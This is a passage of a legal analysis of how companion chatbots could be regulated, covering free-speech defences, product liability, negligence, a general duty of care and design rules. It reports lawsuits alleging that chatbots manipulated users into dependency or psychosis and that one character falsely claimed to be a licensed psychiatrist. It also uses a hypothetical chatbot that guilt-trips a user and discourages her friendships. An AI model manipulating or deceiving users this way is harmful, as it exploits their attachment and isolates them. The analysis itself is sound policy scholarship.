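Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The company asked the court to dismiss her claims, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. It compared the chatbots to characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

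On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Courthouse News. She left the question open, saying only that she was "not prepared" to hold that they were speech "at this stage". According to MTSU's centre for First Amendment studies, she also found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech" and that the company could rely on that right in its defence.

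The parties reported a settlement in principle on 7 January 2026, before any final ruling on the merits (Figueroa 2026, *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*). No appeals court is known to have reviewed Conway's order, and other judges do not have to follow it.

Critics thought the judge had made an easy question hard. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the decision unfortunate. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that video games have the same protection as books, and a chatbot's replies are more like a book than a video game is. It is harder to say whose speech the replies are, since nobody at the company chose the words, but that matters less if users have their own right to read them. Anyone drafting a pattern-based duty should assume that courts will treat the output as speech.

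A later Supreme Court decision makes that assumption safer. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a licensed counsellor challenged Colorado's ban on therapy that tries to change a child's sexual orientation or gender identity. The state defended the ban as a regulation of treatment. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court held 8–1 that the ban restricted speech as applied to her talk therapy, and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny. Justice Gorsuch wrote that her speech "does not become conduct just because the State may call it that", as quoted in CAFE's *Case Brief SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban Chiles v. Salazar*.

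*Chiles* concerned a human speaker, but it exposes a serious weakness in the draft duty. The Court objected that Colorado's law allowed counsellors to express some views and not others. Under the draft, Theo could send Nadia any number of messages encouraging her to see Priya, but a regulator could count every message that discouraged her. Kagan and Sotomayor wrote separately that a more neutral law might be a harder case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). A neutral version of this rule would have to stop chatbots from pressing users either to see their friends or to avoid them, which would also block some of the most helpful messages they send to lonely people.

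OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defence in a suit over the Florida State University shooting. One victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court is not known to have ruled on the defence.

Companies might also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This defence would probably fail for Theo's messages, because the company's own system generated them and the statute does not protect content that a company helped create. The defence would be stronger for a character description that a user wrote and the app merely displayed. No known appeals court decision settles how Section 230 applies to generated text.

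### What users could lose

The best argument against the duty is about users rather than companies. Millions of adults choose to talk to companion chatbots, and the duty would let the government decide what those chatbots may write to them. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide which outputs to allow.

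A company that feared penalties might remove much more than manipulation. The draft exempts fiction, but a company's software might still flag role-plays like Marta's. The cheapest way to comply would be to stop every character from pleading, sulking or missing anyone, though characters in novels and films often do all three. The draft also exempts "genuine" therapy, so a regulator would have to decide which therapy is genuine, and after *Chiles* a court would examine that decision closely.

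Many precedents also favor companies. Courts have repeatedly dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful media, including some that blamed speech for a child's suicide, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors*. A chatbot differs from a film because it replies to one person and can use what that person has confided. But strict scrutiny still requires good evidence of harm. In the 2011 video-game case, the Supreme Court gave little weight to studies that showed correlation rather than causation. The main weakness of the research linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness is that it, too, shows only correlation.

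### Contact, design and deception

A regulator's best argument is that much of the problem comes from company decisions unrelated to opinions, such as how many notifications to send, whether to stop them when a user asks, and how easily someone can close an account. A regulator could limit these things without reading any messages. Courts usually review such content-neutral rules more leniently, and the government need only avoid restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

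Arkansas tried a broader version of this argument for social media. Act 901 of 2025 banned any design, algorithm or feature that a platform "knows, or should have known" causes users to buy illegal drugs, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. The state said it was regulating conduct, such as a new type of "like" button or late-night notifications, according to MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*. In December 2025, Judge Timothy Brooks blocked the Act in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

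Brooks's reasoning would be a problem for the draft duty too. Arkansas argued that its law based liability only on results, whatever content caused them. Brooks answered that certain content is known to be associated with certain results, so a platform would have to restrict that content to avoid liability. AEI's *Denying Everyone's Access to Lawful Speech to Protect a Vulnerable Few* takes the same view, at least about drugs, eating disorders and suicide. Addiction is less clearly tied to particular content, which leaves more room for rules about features that make a product hard to leave.

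California has so far done better with a more specific law, SB 976, which requires parental consent before children can use personalised feeds and limits their use to an hour a day by default. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to block the law while the case continues. Masnick (2026), a technology writer, strongly objects to the ruling, arguing that it protects a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. The ruling is preliminary and concerns children, so it offers limited support for a law that would protect Nadia.

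A regulator could also argue deception, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. According to the law firm Dechert, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's maker in May 2026 over "Emilie", a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. The argument is harder to apply to "I was starting to think you'd forgotten me", because a court can't check that statement the way it can check a licence, and Nadia knew that Theo was software.

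It is also unclear whether such a message is commercial speech. Figueroa wants the law to ban undisclosed advertising in companion chats because users reasonably believe they are having a personal conversation, not dealing with a business. That is a good reason to ban hidden adverts, but the same belief makes Theo's other messages harder to describe as commercial. A message urging Nadia to buy a subscription so that Theo won't be lonely would be easier to regulate than one urging her to stay up late.

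The table applies these arguments to the draft. No known ruling has tested such rules on chatbots, so the last column is a judgment.

| Rule | Best argument for it | Main weakness | Chance in an American court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop unwanted contact when a user objects | The right to be left alone | Some objections are part of a role-play | Good |
| Do not obstruct a user who is leaving | It concerns how the product works | A ban on clinging replies depends on their content | Good for account controls, uncertain for replies |
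| Do not use guilt or threats of loss | Repeated pressure can exploit users | Fiction and friendships are full of guilt | Poor |
| Do not discourage relationships | It protects users from isolation | It favours one viewpoint | Very poor |
| Do not reinforce dangerous false beliefs | It could prevent severe harm | A regulator decides what is true | Poor, unless the company knew of a specific danger |

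### Does counting make the duty clear enough?

A law can also be unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it however they like. Courts are especially strict about vagueness when a law affects speech. Brooks called Act 901 "unconstitutionally vague", partly because it set no clear standard of conduct for platforms, according to TechRadar's *"Unconstitutional": Federal judge blocks Arkansas social media safety law*.

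The draft's threshold of ten days in six weeks makes clear only how often the conduct must happen. Somebody still has to decide whether "hope they actually listen to you this time" discourages a friendship. Suppose Theo makes a debatable remark on 20 evenings. If one careful reviewer counts 12 of them and another counts eight, only the first would find the company over the threshold. Regulation F avoids this problem because it counts phone calls, which everyone can recognise.

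The regulator can also bring a case below the ten-day threshold, which restores much of the uncertainty the threshold was meant to remove. To satisfy an American court, a legislature might have to make the threshold a true safe harbour, at least for penalties, and accept that some companies would stay just below it.

A narrower rule would need less judgment. For example, it could require the app to have a button that ends the conversation, and bar the chatbot from sending anything more until the user returns. The company would know exactly what to do, and the rule would apply to every message regardless of its content. The chatbot could still ask for ten more minutes when a user types goodnight, but the user could press the button instead and leave without reading a reply.

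### The European test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which applies in the UK, protects expression and the right to receive information. But it allows a restriction that has a clear basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as protecting health or the rights of others, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition requires a pressing social need and a proportionate response. The European Court of Human Rights generally gives governments more freedom to regulate commercial speech than political speech.

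The draft duty fits this test better. A European court would not automatically apply strict scrutiny just because the duty concerns the content of messages, and Article 10 sets no general requirement of recklessness. The duty must still be precise enough for a company, with legal advice, to foresee its consequences to a reasonable degree. Published examples of manipulative and acceptable replies would help.

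The court would also consider the evidence of harm, the size of any penalty and whether a milder measure would work. An order to remove the clinging goodbyes would take away very little that Nadia wanted to read. If changing a few of Theo's replies would solve the problem, an order to shut it down would be much harder to justify.

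## Would another form of liability work better?

Another form of liability would probably not work better on its own. Product liability and negligence can compensate people who suffer serious injury, but they offer little to someone like Nadia, whose companion chatbot took up some of her time and perhaps weakened a friendship. Rules about particular design features are easier to enforce, but companies can work around them. A general duty of care would cover almost everything, and a regulator with the power to enforce one might not need a separate duty about patterns of conduct.

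| Approach | Does it reach harm that builds up? | Who must prove what? | Does it need private conversations? | Does it prevent harm or compensate for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-based duty | Yes | The regulator: a pattern and likely harm | Not for a product-wide pattern | Mainly prevents |
| Product liability | Yes, if it ends in a recognised injury | The user: a defect that caused the injury | Nearly always | Mainly compensates |
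| Negligence | Yes, if it ends in a recognised injury | The user: carelessness that caused the injury | Nearly always | Mainly compensates |
| General duty of care | Yes | The regulator: a failure to take reasonable steps | Sometimes | Mainly prevents |
| Rules based on family law | Yes | Depends on the rules a legislature adopts | Depends on the rules | Mainly prevents |
| Direct design rules | Only if the listed features cause it | The regulator: the product breaks the rule | No | Prevents |

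### Suing over a defective product

Under product liability law, a company must pay for injuries that a defect in its product causes, often even if the company was careful. The defect can be a flawed design or a missing warning. The biggest test for chatbots is in San Francisco. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the one over Adam Raine's death, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

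The plaintiffs' argument already resembles a course-of-conduct claim. In the memorandum asking for coordination, they allege, much as Florida does, that several features of ChatGPT together made users dependent on it, and they add its constant availability to the list. A jury that accepted this could consider what months of conversation did to the user and decide whether the design was to blame, without finding any single message unlawful.

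Some of the newer suits come from survivors who describe gradual harm. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced two such suits in October. Both plaintiffs say ChatGPT manipulated them for months until they developed psychosis, from which they are now recovering. Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued in May for psychological harm that he says built up over several months of 2025. According to Tech Observer, he alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide that year. If that is true, his would also be a strong case under a pattern-based duty, because the company would have known of the danger.

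OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If the court agreed, the plaintiffs would lose the claims that don't depend on carelessness, but they could still sue for negligence. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to Nadia's chatbot, Theo. The timing of its notifications is clearly part of the design. Theo also told her that it's hard for people who have never been lonely to understand, which expresses an idea, but the way the company designed the character may lead the app to make such comments.

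In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps plaintiffs because the company has the test results and the user doesn't. But each plaintiff must still prove causation, the point OpenAI disputes most strongly in the Raine case.

The EU has legislated that software, including AI systems, counts as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Users must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. However, once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The directive covers medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a user who became seriously depressed might have a claim, but Nadia would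 not because she isn't ill.

A chatbot company might also argue that the harm came from information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly under the old directive in 2021, in a case about a reader who injured her skin by following a newspaper's bad advice to treat pain with grated horseradish. The court held that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because its design shapes what it writes to each user, but no court is known to have considered this difference under the new directive.

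The UK has not made the same change. Parliament wrote the Consumer Protection Act 1987 with physical goods in mind, and it is doubtful whether a downloaded app counts as a product under it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025, partly because of software and AI. For now, British users would mostly have to rely on negligence, and English courts do not normally award negligence damages for distress short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Scholars have also begun to work on liability rules specifically for these products. One example is Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero's *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, which Figueroa cites.

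### Negligence and the social media verdict

A negligence claim avoids the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. The user must show that the company owed her a duty of care and injured her through carelessness. Companies often deny the duty. In a suit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360. That argument would be weaker if the injured person were the user, because the company deals with users directly.

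The closest known verdict concerns social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed or operated their platforms, and that this was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. The jury also found that both companies knew their platforms could be dangerous for minors and failed to warn of this adequately, according to Newsday. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). Both companies disagreed with the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026).

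The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for the gradual effects of a design. It is less helpful to Nadia, because it rests partly on what the companies knew about the danger to minors.

Plaintiffs also give up privacy when they sue. To show that a chatbot changed her, a user has to put her conversations in evidence, and the company will look for other explanations in the rest of her life. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that before another round of social media trials in California, companies and teenage plaintiffs argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Nadia might have to answer questions about how often she saw her friends before she installed the app, and why she had moved to a new city.

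A lawsuit can sometimes prevent harm. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he would use it against her again. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). But the order covered only his account and did not change how ChatGPT responds to anyone else.

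Damages also work badly when a product does a little harm to many people. In the invented experiment described earlier, the clinging goodbyes isolated about 800 of the 4,000 people who lost touch with their friends. If all 4,000 sued with no other evidence, they would all lose, because the chance that the goodbyes had isolated any one of them would be only about 20%. If 7,000 had lost touch instead, that chance would be 54%, and all of them could win, including the 3,200 who would have lost touch anyway. In either case, a regulator could order the company to change the goodbyes.

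### A general duty of care

Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, argue that lawmakers should stop trying to list every harm. They examined the New York and California laws, an Australian industry code and OpenAI's own policies. They think these all focus too much on particular outputs, features or groups of users, when the underlying problem is the power a company gains over people by controlling a relationship they value.

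They propose a general duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. Specific rules would remain, but following them would not be enough to satisfy the duty. The duty would cover Nadia's six weeks without a need to count days. It would also cover conduct that the draft duty leaves out, such as changing a companion's personality overnight when users are deeply attached to it.

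For enforcement, Fraser and colleagues favour something like the Australian code, which industry drafted and a regulator enforces with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. It requires companies to handle complaints, report every year and employ trust and safety staff. It also applies to platforms that distribute AI models, so it can reach companies that supply small app makers. (The three researchers disclose that one of them has an honorary advisory role with the regulator.) However, the code mainly covers content such as pornography and self-harm material. The researchers think OpenAI's policies deal better with emotional reliance, but nobody outside the company can enforce those policies.

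The main weakness of a general duty is that companies would not know how much it required of them. Fraser and colleagues expect companies to demand precise limits. They note that the UK set out to create a broad duty of care for online platforms but ended up with fairly specific rules that protect compliant companies. They suggest courts could limit the duty with established ideas such as reasonableness, but they leave the details to later work.

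"Best interests" would be especially hard to interpret for a companion chatbot. It may be in Nadia's interests to go to bed, but she is an adult and may prefer to talk for another hour. A company that cut her off every night for her own good would be controlling her too. A duty to avoid manipulating her is narrower and leaves that choice to her. In the United States, a general duty could also be challenged for setting no clear standard, which is part of why a judge blocked the Arkansas social media law.

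### Family law as a model

In *AI Companions and Family Law*, the law professor Clare Huntington argues that consumer and tort law can help, but that people don't treat an AI companion like an ordinary purchase. They become attached to it, which makes them vulnerable to abuse and exploitation. Huntington looks to family law, which governments already use to support good relationships and intervene in abusive ones, often by correcting an imbalance of power.

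In Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, Huntington says that users feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot but are "actually in a relationship with a tech company". A coercive-control charge would probably fail on the relationship requirement, but a legislature could avoid that requirement by creating a new category for companies that sell simulated relationships. Huntington suggests that regulators ask whether users can detach, whether they know the empathy is artificial, and whether anything protects them from relying on it too much.

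Family law may be most useful as a model for how these relationships end. Divorce law gives couples a process for dividing property and arranging their separate lives, but a company can end a companion relationship in an afternoon. Figueroa describes Chinese women who suffered psychological distress in 2023 when a popular "boyfriend app" closed abruptly. Fraser and colleagues note that users reported emotional loss when OpenAI made ChatGPT less human-like. The draft duty, which protects people who want to leave, doesn't help users whose companion disappears. A regulator could require companies to give notice before closing or greatly changing a companion, and to let users keep a copy of their conversations.

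Huntington accepts that the fit is imperfect and does not suggest treating chatbots as spouses. Family law usually balances the interests of two or more people, such as parents who both want custody of a child, so it offers less guidance on a relationship between one person and a product. Lawmakers can use it to identify which interests to protect, but it doesn't settle who can sue, what they must prove or how large a penalty should be. Huntington's more specific suggestions, such as requiring expertise or licensing for therapy chatbots, would not cover Theo, which doesn't offer therapy. The approach is therefore more useful for drafting a duty than as a separate form of liability.

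### Direct design rules

A legislature could avoid most disputes about proof by regulating the product's features. It could ban obstacles to closing an account, limit notifications, set a minimum age and require reminders to take a break. Supporters can point out that companies would know exactly what to do, and that an inspector could check compliance with most of the rules using a test account. Nobody would have to read a user's conversations or decide whether a message was manipulative. The table gives invented examples.

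| Rule | How an inspector could check it | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Users can close an account in two taps | Close a test account | Have the chatbot plead with users who mention leaving |
| No more than one notification a day | Count them on a test phone | Send one that is more emotional and better timed |
| No users under 18 | Try to register as a child | Accept whatever age the user types |
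| A break reminder after an hour | Chat for an hour | Have the chatbot joke about the reminder and carry on |

A company doesn't have to plan any of this, since selecting for longer sessions could have the same effect. Rules like these would also not cover the comments about Nadia's friends.

Fraser and colleagues support age limits and reminders that a chatbot isn't human, but say these are not enough. Like Krook, they doubt that reminders will stop users becoming attached to a chatbot, but they favour them because they cost little and may help some people. Age limits protect children as a group, but adults can also become vulnerable for a time, for example after an illness or when they have nobody to talk to. Fraser and colleagues also warn that children may already rely on a chatbot, so companies should tell them before cutting off their access.

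Design rules work best where there is a clear line that a company can't easily blur. Figueroa's proposed ban on undisclosed advertising in companion chats has such a line, because the company has either placed an advert in the conversation or it hasn't. Figueroa argues that one such advert may do trivial economic harm, but that the harm becomes large across a whole market. However, the ban would not affect open selling. Figueroa also mentions a man who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend, and he presumably knew he was paying.

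### Which to combine, and which would replace the duty

Design rules combine well with a pattern-based duty and should probably come first. If Nadia's app had a button that ended the conversation and could send only one notification a week, the company would have fewer opportunities to pressure her. The regulator could then use the pattern-based duty against conduct that is harder to describe in advance, such as the comments about her friends, and against companies that evade the rules.

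Product liability and negligence should remain available alongside the duty, because an order to change a chatbot doesn't compensate someone it has already injured. The duty could also make injured users' claims easier to prove. Under the EU directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm the user suffered. If a legislature made the pattern-based duty such a requirement, an injured user could rely on a breach to establish the defect, but would still have to establish causation.

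A general duty of care is the only alternative that could make the pattern-based duty unnecessary, and only if a regulator could enforce it before anyone was injured and had to consider how conduct builds up. The draft's list of conduct and its ten-day threshold could then become guidance on what the general duty requires. Without such guidance, officials with the power to act on a pattern might still judge one message at a time, as the police in Northumberland judged one call at a time. A country that already has a general duty could issue the guidance without a new law. Elsewhere, the pattern-based duty might be easier to pass because it is narrower, so companies could see more clearly what it required.
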